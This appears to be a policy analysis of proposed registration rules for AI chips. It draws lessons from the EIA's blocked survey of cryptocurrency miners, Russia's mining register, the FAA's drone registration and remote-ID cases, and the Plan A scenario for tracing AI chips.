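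Neither farm could start training a large model immediately. Miners usually connect each card to the computer through one data lane instead of the standard sixteen, because mining requires almost no communication. Training across many cards requires a lot, so the owner would have to rebuild the machines with different motherboards and a faster network. A skilled owner could do this, so the drafters have some reason to count the RTX 3090s. The case for counting the RX 580s is weak, because they also lack newer cards' dedicated circuits for AI arithmetic.

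### The emergency survey of American miners

On January 24, 2024, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, asked the Office of Management and Budget for emergency permission to survey cryptocurrency miners. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires that office to approve federal forms. EIA had little firm data. Its *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) gave a preliminary estimate of 0.6% to 2.3% for mining's share of national electricity use.

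EIA's request, *Cryptocurrency Mining Facilities* (2024), gave three main reasons for haste. The price of bitcoin had risen by about 50% in three months, which encouraged more mining. A cold snap was straining the grid in the central United States. Mining had also affected electricity prices in Plattsburgh, New York, in 2018. The agency admitted that it could not "quantitatively assess the likelihood of public harm". The budget office approved the survey in two days.

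The survey was mandatory and monthly, with possible fines for companies that failed to respond. TheEnergyMag's *What the US Wants to Know Exactly in the Bitcoin Mining Survey* (2024) lists the questions. For each site, a company had to give:

- the address and geographic coordinates
- total electricity use and the percentage that went to mining
- the electric utility and the top five energy suppliers, with the amount from each
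- the number of mining machines, their average age and the age of the newest
- the highest and average electric load, and the maximum and average hash rate (guesses per second)

This is close to what a chip register would collect, with hash rate in place of TPP. The draft agreement would also require serial numbers and details of how the chips connect, but not the names of energy suppliers.

EIA sent the form only to businesses, and its *Supporting Statement* excludes people who mine on personal computers at home. The statement identifies 82 companies with about 150 sites and estimates that the largest 25 had about 95% of the capacity the agency could identify. A size threshold could therefore have exempted 57 companies, or 70% of the total, while missing about 5% of known capacity. EIA promised only to consider such a threshold later.

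### Half an hour or forty

The EIA estimated that each monthly response would take half an hour, for a total of 246 hours across all 82 companies over six months. It valued the time at $87.36 an hour, the average cost of one of its own employees, which came to $21,491, or $262 per company. On February 9 it proposed to continue the survey for three more years. Its notice in the Federal Register (2024) kept the half-hour estimate and put the yearly total at 492 hours and $42,981. The agency expected no other costs except those of keeping information that companies would keep anyway.

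Riot Platforms, a publicly traded company that mines bitcoin in Rockdale, Texas, estimated that its employees had already spent at least 40 hours on the first response, according to Texas Blockchain Council's *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2024). That is 80 times the official figure and about a sixth of the time the agency had expected the whole industry to spend over six months.

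Riot was suing to stop the survey, so it had a reason to overestimate the time needed. It is also a large miner, and a company with one small site would probably have needed less time. First responses take longest, and the EIA planned to fill in unchanged answers on later forms. Even so, half an hour was hardly plausible for a company that had to collect machine ages, loads and supplier shares for several sites. The agency's survey specialists reviewed the form, but the agency didn't describe any trial with miners.

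At the agency's hourly rate, Riot's 40 hours would cost about $3,500, close to the high-case estimate of $3,320 for a small firm's first chip declaration. The episode casts more doubt on official time estimates than on whether firms can afford to register.

### The lawsuit and the settlement

Riot and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, sued in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, in Waco, on February 22, the day before the first responses were due. They raised several kinds of objections, and the judge treated them differently in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024).

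| Type | What the miners objected to | How the court responded |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | The agency had shown no real emergency | The miners would probably win on this point |
| Procedure | The approval lasted 189 days, but the statute allows 180 and the regulations 90 | No specific ruling |
| Procedure | The agency had neither consulted miners nor published advance notice | No specific ruling |
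| Cost | Companies could not recover the cost of staff time from the government | Accepted as irreparable harm |
| Penalties | Companies had to comply with an unlawful survey or risk fines | The threat was still credible |
| Confidentiality | Competitors could reconstruct a company's operation from its answers | No detailed analysis, but the agency had to lock away the data |

The court granted the order on February 23, blocking the government for 14 days from requiring responses from Riot or the council's members. The EIA had offered not to enforce the survey until March 25, but the judge found this insufficient because the promise did not bind the other agencies. After looking at the form, the judge called the 30-minute estimate "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading".

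The cost mattered legally because it was unrecoverable. The federal government is generally immune from claims for damages, so even a modest expense can count as irreparable harm if the rule later proves invalid. A small chip owner could make the same argument against a hurried national register, and could point to much larger costs if the rule also required moving servers.

The confidentiality objection was stronger than the court's brief treatment suggests. Although the EIA had written that it expected no sensitive questions, it promised to withhold only contact details and electricity bills, and only as far as public-records law allowed. It could share a company's answers with other federal agencies or congressional committees, and officials could use them for law enforcement. Where mining was highly concentrated, the agency also reserved the option of publishing the energy use and location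 of individual sites.

Some miners feared what would come after the survey. TheEnergyMag quotes Marty Bent, co-founder of the mining firm Standard Bitcoin, who saw the survey as a first step toward an attack on the whole industry. Changing the form or the time estimate would not have addressed that concern.

The agency withdrew the emergency survey on February 26. The settlement of March 1, recorded in Texas Blockchain Council's *Notice of Agreement* (2024), required it to destroy any responses it had received and replace its February 9 proposal with a new one, open to public comment for 60 days. The government paid $2,199.45 in legal costs but admitted no wrongdoing, and the miners kept the right to challenge a later survey. The agency told Fortune (2024) that it still hoped to work with miners to inform the public about their energy use.

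The case therefore ended without a judgment on whether the government may collect this information. The objection that contributed most to the order was procedural, and the agency could have avoided it by following the ordinary process. For the chip register, that process's 60-day comment period would use up half of the draft agreement's 120-day deadline. Congress could exempt the register from the Paperwork Reduction Act, but owners would then lose their chance to correct a bad estimate before the rule took effect.

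### From miners to data centers

Utility Dive reported that the EIA planned another survey of miners, this time with public comment. By 2026 the agency had turned to data centers in general. In March, EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies. The agency's head, Tristan Abbey, told Laila Kearney of Reuters that the pilots would build a "patchwork quilt" of knowledge before a main survey. In April, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) published a reply in which Abbey said the agency planned a mandatory survey through the normal notice-and-comment procedure.

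The agency proposed that survey on November 27, 2026. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), it would go once a year to data centers designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment. The EIA expects 1,400 responses and 12,200 hours of work, at a total cost of $1,158,268, or about 8.7 hours and $827 per response. Comments are due by January 26, 2027, and the EIA does not specify in the notice whether the survey will be mandatory.

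The new estimate is 17 times the old one per response. The yearly totals are much closer, at 8.7 hours for the new estimate and 6 for the old, because under the old plan miners would have had to respond every month. The agency would publish the results only in aggregate, under a law that protects statistical data, which should answer much of the objection about confidentiality.

A chip register could copy the annual schedule, the pilots and the comment period, but the confidentiality rule would be harder to copy because inspectors would need to know who owns which chips. A statistical agency can also tolerate missing a few sites, whereas a missing cluster of a few hundred H100s could be what an AI inspector is looking for.

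The one-megawatt floor exempts nearly all the small owners that a 16-chip threshold would cover. If a server with eight H100s needs about 10 kilowatts, one megawatt can power 100 servers, or 800 chips, which is 50 times the draft's limit. Comma.ai's 450-kilowatt data center would be exempt, as would both mining farms in the table.

### The Russian register and its household exemption

Under a Russian law that took effect on November 1, 2024, companies and sole proprietors must join a register kept by the Federal Tax Service before they mine cryptocurrency. They must also report the coins they obtain and the digital addresses that hold them. Firms that host other people's machines have to register too.

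In Russia, individuals can mine without registering if they stay below a monthly electricity limit, reported as 6,000 kilowatt-hours. They still owe tax on what they earn. The limit allows an average load of about 8.2 kilowatts, far more than most homes use. That is enough to run two typical bitcoin machines of 3.5 kilowatts each, but not three.

The household limit of 6,000 kilowatt-hours a month works reasonably well for bitcoin, where electricity use roughly follows the scale of the business. It would work badly for AI chips, because the computing power it allowed would depend on the chip. Not counting other equipment, 6,000 kilowatt-hours would run either 23 RTX 3090s (3.3 H100-equivalents) or 11 H100s for a month. A server with eight B200s (18 H100-equivalents) that averages 10 kilowatts when in use could run for about 80% of the month within the limit.

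Official statements suggest that most miners stayed off the register at first. In June 2025, Deputy Finance Minister Ivan Chebeskov said that only about 30% had joined and that the government had not yet achieved its goal of bringing the industry out of the shadow economy. The figure is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many unregistered miners there are, and he did not make clear whether the other 70% included people whom the law exempts. It also counts miners rather than machines, so the register could cover much more than 30% of the industry's electricity use if the largest firms registered first.

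Russian miners probably have stronger reasons than paperwork to stay off the register. Registration exposes a miner's income to the tax service. Mining is also banned in several regions, in some only during the winter, so an operator there could not become legal by registering. Elsewhere, miners profit from paying the low household price for electricity or from bypassing the meter. Rosseti, the state-controlled grid company, estimated its 2024 losses from illegal mining at about 1.3 billion rubles.

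The Russian government responded with new ways to find miners and proposals for heavier penalties. In July 2025, the Energy Ministry said officials had compiled a register of mining equipment to help regions identify who was using electricity to mine. Proposals that year included fines of up to about 2 million rubles for businesses that mined illegally. At the end of December, the Justice Ministry published a draft law that would make unregistered mining a crime if it caused major damage or earned a large income. Its penalties ranged from fines and compulsory labor to five years in prison for the most serious cases, such as those involving organized groups. The final laws may differ from these proposals.

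The household exemption almost certainly reduced the burden. Someone with one or two machines does not have to become a sole proprietor or file regular reports, and the tax service does not have to process thousands of entries for very small miners.

The exemption probably also helped some larger operators hide, though there is no official count of them. An operator could divide machines among the homes of relatives or tenants to keep each meter under the limit. The farm with 120 RTX 3090s would need six homes, each with 20 cards and using about 5,100 kilowatt-hours a month. The exemption cannot explain all of the hidden mining, because operators who bypass the meter are hidden with or without it, and commercial sites that use hundreds of thousands of kilowatt-hours were never eligible.

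Miners can also split their equipment across homes more easily than anyone training a large model can. Mining machines work independently, so an owner can spread a farm over several homes with almost no loss of output. Cards that train one large model together must exchange results constantly, and home internet connections would slow them severely. A household exemption in a chip register would therefore be harder to exploit for large training runs than Russia's exemption is for mining, although an owner could still use the separate cards to run finished models or train small ones.

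Russia's motives also make the two exemptions hard to compare. Every unregistered miner may cost the state some tax, and a few dozen machines on one street can overload a local transformer, so small operators matter even if they never work together. For AI training, a household with three H100-equivalents matters only if it can combine its chips with many others. Electricity companies can help find a hidden mining farm because its load is large and constant. They would have much more trouble finding a single B200 server, which uses about as much power as three bitcoin machines.

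## Hobbyists: home machines and the American drone register

One of the largest AI machines that individuals have described online has 14 RTX 3090 gaming cards. Its owner, who posts on the forum Hacker News as jacquesm, limits each card to about 275 watts and runs the machine on four 1,600-watt power supplies. The cards have a combined Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 14 × 2,272 = 31,808, or 2.0 H100-equivalents, which is an eighth of the threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

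Other enthusiasts have built on a similar scale. *Serving AI From The Basement* (Osman, 2024) describes a server with eight RTX 3090s, meant for running one of Meta's largest open models. Techyon's *Architecting a Multi-Node Home Data Center for Local LLM Deployment* describes a home setup in which two of the machines hold four gaming cards each. 0dev's *A Reddit User Documents a Multi-Year Local AI GPU Cluster Build* describes someone who had one gaming card in 2023 and now has a server with four RTX 6000s and four RTX 3090s. The investment firm a16z built a workstation with four RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q cards, a low-power version. It is not a home machine, but it can run from an ordinary American wall outlet.

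The table assumes prices of $800 for each RTX 3090, 3090 Ti or 5070 Ti and $8,500 for each RTX PRO 6000. The power figures come mainly from the makers' ratings for the cards, except for the first and last machines. The Reddit user's RTX 6000s could be any of several generations, so that row shows the maximum.

| Machine | Cards | H100-equivalents | Power | Assumed cost of cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
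| Home machine with its own circuit | 14 RTX 3090 | 2.0 | 3.9 kW | $11,200 |
| Basement server | 8 RTX 3090 | 1.1 | 2.8 kW | $6,400 |
| Home data center | 4 RTX 3090 Ti, 4 RTX 5070 Ti | 1.4 | 3.2 kW | $6,400 |
| Reddit user's server | 4 RTX 6000, 4 RTX 3090 | up to 2.6 | up to 3.8 kW | up to $37,200 |
| Investment firm's workstation | 4 RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q | 1.8 | 1.65 kW | $34,000 |

None of these machines comes near 8 H100-equivalents, let alone 16. Even the two servers in a16z's *Building an Efficient GPU Server with NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090s/5090s*, with eight RTX 4090s each, would total only 5.3. People who own larger systems may prefer not to describe them publicly.

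Some of these owners would probably dislike a register for reasons beyond its paperwork. The builder of the basement server, posting as XMasterrrr in the Hacker News discussion *Serving AI from the Basement*, said data privacy was part of the main reason for the project. The Reddit user also cited privacy, as well as wanting a system that works offline.

### Household circuits and desk-side machines

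A standard American circuit supplies 15 amps at 120 volts, or 1,800 watts, and electricians normally limit loads that run for hours to 80% of that, or 1,440 watts. The a16z workstation can draw 1,650 watts, so it would need a slightly lower power limit for long jobs. The machine with 14 cards needs far more power than one such circuit can supply, and jacquesm had to install an extra three-phase supply.

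A determined owner could run five of the a16z workstations, which together have 8.9 H100-equivalents, on a 50-amp, 240-volt circuit of the kind that charges an electric car. Such a circuit can deliver 9.6 kilowatts continuously. To exceed 16 H100-equivalents, the owner would need 37 of the same cards in ten machines, drawing up to 16.5 kilowatts. Many American houses have a large enough electricity supply for that, but the cards alone would cost about $315,000.

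Used RTX 3090s are a much cheaper way for an individual to reach 16 H100-equivalents, but a less convenient one. At the assumed price, the 112 cards needed to cross the line would cost about $90,000. Even at jacquesm's reduced setting, they would draw 31 kilowatts and give off as much heat as 20 space heaters.

Desk-side machines with data-center chips make it more convenient to keep powerful AI hardware at home. NVIDIA's DGX Station is a tower with one B300-generation chip. The DGX Spark fits in one hand and has about an eighth of an H100's capacity. The table shows how many units of each product would exceed each of three thresholds. The RTX PRO 6000 figures are for the full-power version.

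| Hardware | To exceed 8 | To exceed 16 | To exceed 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 56 | 112 | 335 |
| RTX 5090 | 19 | 38 | 114 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 16 | 32 | 95 |
| DGX Spark | 64 | 127 | 381 |
| DGX Station, 16-bit score | 4 | 8 | 22 |
| DGX Station, 4-bit score | 3 | 5 | about 14 |

At an assumed $90,000 each, the five to eight DGX Stations needed to cross the draft's threshold would cost $450,000 to $720,000. The 1,280-gigabyte memory test in the later text by Scher and colleagues could apply to an owner with far fewer machines. Each machine has roughly 250 gigabytes of memory on the GPU, which can also use nearly 500 gigabytes attached to the main processor. An owner would exceed the limit with two machines if both kinds of memory count, or with five or six if only the memory on the GPU counts.

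At a threshold of 48, almost no individual would have to register unless they ran a business from home. At 16, the rule would reach a few wealthy enthusiasts, anyone who bought a server with eight B200s, and former cryptocurrency miners who kept a large stock of recent cards. A threshold of 8 would add people with 19 or more top gaming cards, who also seem to be rare. The drafters' claim that the rule would have little effect on hobbyists is therefore consistent with the machines people have described.

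It may not fit them for long. If workstation cards improved as fast as NVIDIA's data-center chips have, a four-card machine would pass 8 H100-equivalents about three years after the a16z model and 16 about four and a half years after it. The wait will probably be longer, because consumer GPUs are improving more slowly than data-center GPUs, according to IAPS. A government that lowered the threshold to keep up with better algorithms would shorten the wait. A threshold of one H100-equivalent would put every machine in the first table on the register.

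### The 2015 drone rule and its 250-gram line

The United States has already tried to register hobbyists. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expected Americans to buy 1.6 million small drones for recreation in 2015, about half of them in the last three months of the year. Pilots were reporting drones near airports and wildfires. The law already required owners to register aircraft, but the FAA had never applied this requirement to model planes, and its paper registration process took half an hour.

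The FAA's *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015) created an online alternative to paper registration. It took effect on December 21, five days after publication, without the usual advance public comment. Anyone who flew a drone outdoors had to give a name, a physical address and an email address, and mark the drone with a registration number, if it weighed more than 250 grams (0.55 pounds) and less than 55 pounds. Hobbyists paid $5 for three years, however many drones they owned, while commercial operators paid $5 for each aircraft.

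The agency estimated that registering would take a hobbyist five minutes, mostly to read safety advice, and valued that time at $19.13 an hour. Including the fee, registering cost each hobbyist about $6.59. The agency put the total cost to the government and owners at $56 million through 2020, compared with $383 million if only commercial operators registered and did so on paper. For both totals, it assumed that every owner would comply and left out the cost of enforcement. An owner who did not comply risked a civil penalty of up to $27,500 or, in a criminal case, a fine of up to $250,000 and three years in prison.

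A task force of manufacturers, retailers, hobbyists and pilots' groups proposed the 250-gram line. Its members wanted to exempt drones that were very unlikely to kill someone on the ground. They began with the energy of a falling object:

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

A 250-gram drone falling at 25 meters a second has ½ × 0.25 × 25² = 78 joules. The task force took 80 joules to the head as having a 30% chance of killing a person. It then estimated deaths per flight hour by multiplying five numbers:

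0.01 failures an hour × 0.0039 people per square meter × 0.02 square meters of target per person × 0.2 of people unprotected × 0.3 chance of death ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁸

That is less than one death in 20 million flight hours. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If drones failed once in 1,000 hours instead of once in 100, the estimated risk would be a tenth as high. The task force also left out collisions with aircraft, the danger that had prompted the rule, for lack of good data. Some members noted that birds averaging four pounds rarely cause fatal crashes and asked for a higher weight limit.

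Even so, the drone threshold had a clearer basis than a threshold of 16 chips. The people who set it could name the harm, write down each step and invite others to correct the numbers. Nobody can yet do the same for the amount of training that makes a model dangerous.

Some people had asked the FAA to register drones by what they could do, such as flying out of sight, following a programmed route or carrying a camera. The agency chose weight because owners could understand and check it easily. A hobbyist can weigh a drone on a kitchen scale, but would have to calculate a graphics card's total processing performance (TPP) from its data sheet.

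### How the rule fell and came back

John Taylor, a model-aircraft hobbyist in the Washington area, challenged the rule in court, representing himself, and won on May 19, 2017. Kavanaugh (2017), writing for a federal appeals court in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta*, relied on a 2012 act in which Congress told the FAA that it "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft".

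The FAA argued that it had made no new rule, because the old duty to register aircraft had always covered models and the agency was only now choosing to enforce it. The court disagreed, because the rule placed new duties, fees and penalties on people who had never had to deal with the FAA. The agency also argued that registration would improve safety. Kavanaugh accepted that it might, but held that a policy benefit could not override the text of the statute. "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler," he wrote. The court struck down the rule for model aircraft and left it in place for other drones.

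Congress reversed the result within seven months. A defense act restored the FAA's rule when the act became law on December 12, 2017 (text reproduced by Rupprecht Law), and the same appeals court noted the change in a later case (D.C. Circuit, 2018). In 2018 Congress also repealed the special protection for model aircraft and replaced it with narrower conditions for recreational flying.

Neither privacy nor the burden on hobbyists played a part in the decision. An agency that tried to register graphics cards under an old statute could lose in the same way, but a register that Congress created directly would not have this weakness.

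### Registration numbers without a compliance rate

The trade site HSToday reported more than 181,000 registrations soon after the system opened. By the end of 2025, hobbyists had made more than 1.66 million registrations in all, according to the FAA's latest forecast.

The number of registrations in force is much smaller and falling. It was 538,172 in mid-2022, and the FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) gives 371,334 for November 2025. In an average month of 2025, about 4,800 new hobbyists registered and 7,700 canceled or let their registration expire. The FAA suspects that people who took up drones during the pandemic have lost interest. Some people may still be flying without having renewed, which the register does not record.

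Nobody appears to have measured what share of hobbyists comply. The FAA estimates that about 1.6 million recreational drones were in use in 2025, but it calculates this by multiplying the number of registered owners by the number of drones they report flying, and both figures leave out owners who never registered.

Import records don't show how many owners failed to register either. In 2023, the United States imported about 373,800 drones in the weight range that requires registration. Commercial operators registered about 125,000 aircraft that year, and about 73,000 new hobbyists signed up. Subtracting the commercial aircraft and one drone for each new hobbyist leaves about 176,000 imports. Hobbyists who had already registered could have bought them without filing again, shops could have kept them in stock, or unregistered owners could be flying them.

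The best available proxy is a free online safety test that all recreational flyers must pass. DroneXL (2022) reported that testing organizations had issued 220,891 certificates by March 2022 and thought the number far too low. That was equal to 41% of the number of hobbyists on the register a few months later, so even among registered hobbyists, most had apparently not met another simple duty. By November 2025 there were more than 1.2 million certificates, over three times the number of hobbyists on the register. But certificates never expire, and people whose drones are too light to require registration also need them, so the later ratio is weak evidence of compliance.

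Compliance with a stricter rule appears to be worse in one group. Since March 2024 the FAA has fully enforced a requirement that most registered drones broadcast their identity in flight. Rupprecht Law checked registered aircraft from four manufacturers and found that 4,612 of them, or 62%, appeared not to comply. All four companies make farm-spraying drones, so the figure can't be applied to hobbyists. The firm's founder also represented the people who challenged the broadcast rule in court, but his explanation, that many of the operators don't know about it, is believable.

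A register of new data-center chips should be easier to check against sales than the drone register, but used gaming cards would be about as hard to trace as drones. A builder who collects 14 of them one at a time may never make a purchase large enough to be noticed.

### Drones that weigh 249 grams

In its 2015 analysis, the FAA assumed that 20% of drones sold would weigh 250 grams or less. It thought manufacturers had some incentive to make more of them, but that technological limits would prevent a large shift through 2020.

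In late 2019 DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, released the Mavic Mini. It weighed 249 grams, a figure DJI printed on the drone, and it carried a stabilized camera and flew for up to 30 minutes. Japan's rules then applied from 200 grams, so DJI sold a 199-gram version there with a smaller battery and a flight time of 18 minutes. For the later Mini 3 Pro, DJI offered a larger battery that took the drone over 250 grams, so an owner could change the drone's legal status by swapping the battery.

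The market turned out very different from the FAA's forecast. Drones under 250 grams made up about two-thirds of American drone imports in 2024, or 310,000 of some 470,000. Many would have been that light without any rule. The FAA cites retail reports that 60% to 70% of these very light drones are toys or starter models. Excluding those leaves about 93,000 to 124,000 more capable drones under 250 grams, compared with 155,000 small drones above that weight. On this rough estimate, around 40% of the drones that a serious hobbyist or a business might buy needed no registration for recreational flying. Imports of the lightest drones then fell to 9,500 in 2025, mostly because shipments from Malaysia collapsed, which had no obvious connection to registration.

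Chip designers have responded to performance thresholds in the same way. In 2023, US export rules began to restrict sales to China of chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 has a TPP of 5,285, and the company then released the RTX 4090 D for the Chinese market, with a TPP of about 4,708. IAPS notes that NVIDIA had already limited the AI performance of some consumer cards for commercial reasons.

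The draft agreement is less exposed to this tactic than the drone rule because it adds up an owner's chips. If gaming cards count, 54 RTX 4090 Ds in one building exceed 16 H100-equivalents, even if NVIDIA designed each card to stay under a per-chip limit. A rule that exempts individual chips below a certain performance would be vulnerable. If a national law ignored every card under 4,800 TPP to spare gamers, a company could fill a warehouse with 4090 Ds and not have to declare any of them.

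DJI avoided the rule by designing a 249-gram drone, but this partly served the regulators' aim because a lighter drone does less damage when it falls. A chip that scores just under a threshold offers no comparable benefit, since someone can make up the difference by buying a few more. An exemption for low-scoring cards would therefore also need to cap how many one owner could hold.

The FAA exempts drones under 250 grams from registration only if they are flown for recreation. Someone who flies the same drone for pay must register it. A chip law could likewise exempt gaming cards in homes but count them in businesses, although someone working from a spare room could reasonably claim that their cards fall into either category.

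### Owners' names and addresses

The 2015 rule created a privacy problem. The FAA planned to let anyone enter a drone's registration number and see the owner's name and address, so that people could trace a drone that had crashed or caused trouble. Since the minimum age for registering was 13, some of those addresses would have belonged to children.

The task force had urged the agency to release only what the law required. Its members pointed out that owners of full-sized aircraft can conceal their identity by registering through a company, whereas most hobbyists would be registering their home addresses. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, wanted the registry to have the same protection that federal law gives to drivers' records. Other commenters feared that a public list would direct thieves to expensive drones.

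By 2022, the FAA's rules allowed only authorized officials to see hobbyists' personal details. There would be even less reason to make a chip register public, because a graphics card, unlike a drone, can't crash onto someone else's property. A chip register would also be more useful to a thief, since the cards in a machine like a16z's are worth about $34,000 and are easy to resell.

Hobbyists must also provide more information than they once did. A hobbyist originally filed one entry for all their drones. Owners of drones with built-in broadcasting equipment must now list each one by make, model and serial number. An owner who accepted a light register of graphics cards would have some reason to expect its requirements to grow too.

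### The challenge to remote identification

A drone's registration number is useful only when someone can read it, usually after a crash, as critics noted in 2015. In 2016 Congress told the FAA to develop a way to identify drones in the air, which led to the remote identification rule of January 2021. The agency compares remote identification to a digital license plate. A drone with built-in equipment must continuously broadcast its serial number, position, altitude and speed, and its operator's position. Anyone nearby can receive the signal on a phone.

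Tyler Brennan, an Air Force pilot who owns the drone shop RaceDayQuads, argued that the rule amounted to constant surveillance without a warrant, in violation of the Fourth Amendment. He asked the court to strike down the whole rule, so he had to show it would be unconstitutional in every situation.

Brennan lost in July 2022. In *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson*, Pillard (2022) wrote for the court that flying a drone outdoors is hardly private, because people don't live in their drones or keep private papers in them, and anyone below can see them.

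The court acknowledged that the government can sometimes violate the Fourth Amendment by tracking people in public, as the Supreme Court had found when police collected days of a suspect's cell phone locations. It said this case was different, partly because the rule required owners to install equipment but did not authorize the police to follow anyone with it. The court also reasoned that the broadcasts revealed little about the rest of a person's life, since the signal reached only about a mile and the average hobbyist flew for 94 minutes a month. The signal did not include the owner's name, and only the FAA could match the serial number to the register, for air safety and security.

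The agency had also dropped a more intrusive first proposal, which would have sent each flight's data over the internet to private companies to store for the FAA. The final rule had no such archive, and the court relied on that in rejecting the comparison with mass surveillance. The court did not decide whether a particular use of the rule, such as tracking one pilot continuously or locating someone inside a home, could be unconstitutional.

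Continuous monitoring of a computer would be more like the design the FAA abandoned. A home server may run all day, and an inspector would have to receive a useful record of its activity and keep it long enough to check it. The court also did not need to decide the government's fallback argument, that aviation is so closely regulated that officials may search without a warrant, so the case offers little help to a government making a similar claim about computers.

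### Shared airspace and private homes

The drone register covers only drones that are flown outdoors, so a person who keeps ten drones in a closet or flies them only in the living room has nothing to register. The FAA explained that its authority covers the national airspace, which begins outdoors. The remote identification rule also exempts indoor flights, and the court in Brennan's case cited that exemption as one reason the rule was lawful. The draft agreement would count graphics cards whether or not they had been switched on, and a hobbyist's cards are almost always inside a home. The closest equivalent to a home computer is therefore a drone kept or flown indoors, which the FAA does not require owners to register.

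Supporters of a chip threshold can reasonably answer that an indoor drone can't endanger strangers, while a model trained in a basement can be copied anywhere in the world. If a home machine could produce something dangerous, being in a home would not be a good reason to ignore it. But at around two H100-equivalents, the machines in the first table would need about 16 years to reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, even at the speed the drafters assume.

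Enforcement also differs. A police officer can see a drone, pick up its signal and ask the pilot for a registration certificate. Officials could detect a computer in a basement only from its heat, noise and electricity bill, none of which reveals what it is calculating. To find that out, they would need the owner's cooperation, software on the machine or permission to enter the house.

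## Privacy and property objections: the Plan A dispute and Montana's right-to-compute law

Even a register that cost nothing to join would face objections about privacy and property. Critics raised these objections in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a long scenario about controlling AI. Its announcement, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. Because neither country trusts the other, each must know where nearly all the AI chips are.

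### Who would have to register under Plan A

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of Plan A's text but is not listed as an author, summarized its chip rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Alexander, 2026). Chip factories, AI chip buyers and the data centers that host the chips would register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell their chips. Data centers that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually, software on the chips would let either government halt them.

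Officials would trace chips already sold through the customer records of companies such as NVIDIA and the chip manufacturer TSMC, then move the chips to licensed data centers. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) reports the group's estimate that this tracing would locate 98.5% of them.

Plan A's rules depend on the type of chip someone owns. They exempt phones, laptops and other consumer hardware, but Alexander mentions no number of AI chips that a buyer could own without registering. Read literally, his summary is stricter than the draft by Scher and colleagues for a laboratory with one server, and more lenient for a company with hundreds of gaming cards.

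| Holding | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Plan A, as Alexander describes it |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 in a laboratory | Exempt | Covered |
| One server with eight H100s | Exempt | Covered |
| Hobbyist's 14 RTX 3090s | Exempt | Exempt |
| Render farm's 40 RTX 5090s | Covered if gaming cards count | Probably exempt |
| Comma.ai's 600 gaming cards | Covered if gaming cards count | Probably exempt |

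The plan may also have some room for small holders of AI chips. It assumes that a cheating government has hidden the missing 1.5% of its chips in a secret project, and it estimates that the project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Chips scattered among unrelated laboratories and small firms should be less dangerous than the same number in one secret project. But any exempt chips would add to the hidden ones, so the plan would have to include an estimate of how many chips are exempt.

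Consumer hardware might not stay exempt. Plan A suggests that if production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might limit it with cap-and-trade (a fixed number of permits that companies can buy and sell), require chips that cannot train AI, or combine the two by capping only chips that can still train AI. Alexander expects production to double in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, or sooner if AI greatly speeds up the economy. He writes that buyers would then pay something like a tax but would not need a license.

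### Controlled medicines and the world's phones

Alexander's main defense is a comparison with addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Their manufacturers and pharmacies must register and pass inspections, and each sale to a patient goes into a database that doctors across the state can consult. Alexander, a psychiatrist, finds the system extremely annoying because it causes extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages. But a month of Xanax still costs about $14, and few people would call the system a surveillance state.

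He guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few percent and move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of regulatory annoyance among American industries. These percentiles are rough. His own estimate was a move from the 40th to the 75th, and a chip expert he consulted estimated a move from the 20th to the 95th.

The comparison fits factories and large cloud companies better than small owners, because patients take their pills home, while chip owners would have to keep their AI chips in a licensed data center. Methadone for addiction is a closer match, since American patients can get it only through certified clinics and often have to take it there. The chip's price also excludes the cost of moving it, which for a firm with one server could be several times larger than a few percent of that price.

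Alexander's second argument is that nobody needs to monitor the laptops of people who own no AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together, and he argues that not even the Chinese government could arrange that secretly. Slow connections and small memories make scattered devices much less useful than their raw speed suggests. The largest successful training run spread over many places had reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips.

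How reassuring this is depends on the size of model a government wants to prevent. A frontier run that needed five to ten percent of the world's phones and computers would take 300 million to 600 million devices, assuming there are six billion in total. If that run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues, 10²⁴ FLOP, is 500 times lower, and a run at the ceiling would take proportionally fewer devices, 600,000 to 1.2 million. That is still a great many to recruit in secret. But on the same assumption about frontier compute, the largest scattered run has already used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the draft's ceiling.

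The estimate also doesn't settle how to treat gaming cards in one room, where the owner can connect them with fast cables. Alexander writes that a device costing less than $40,000, his price for one H100, does not contain this type of chip. That is a fair guide for laptops, but an RTX PRO 6000 has half an H100's capacity and costs about $8,500.

### What a register would reveal

Officials can use a register to see who owns valuable hardware and where they keep it. For people who run AI at home to protect their privacy, giving the government that information defeats part of the purpose.

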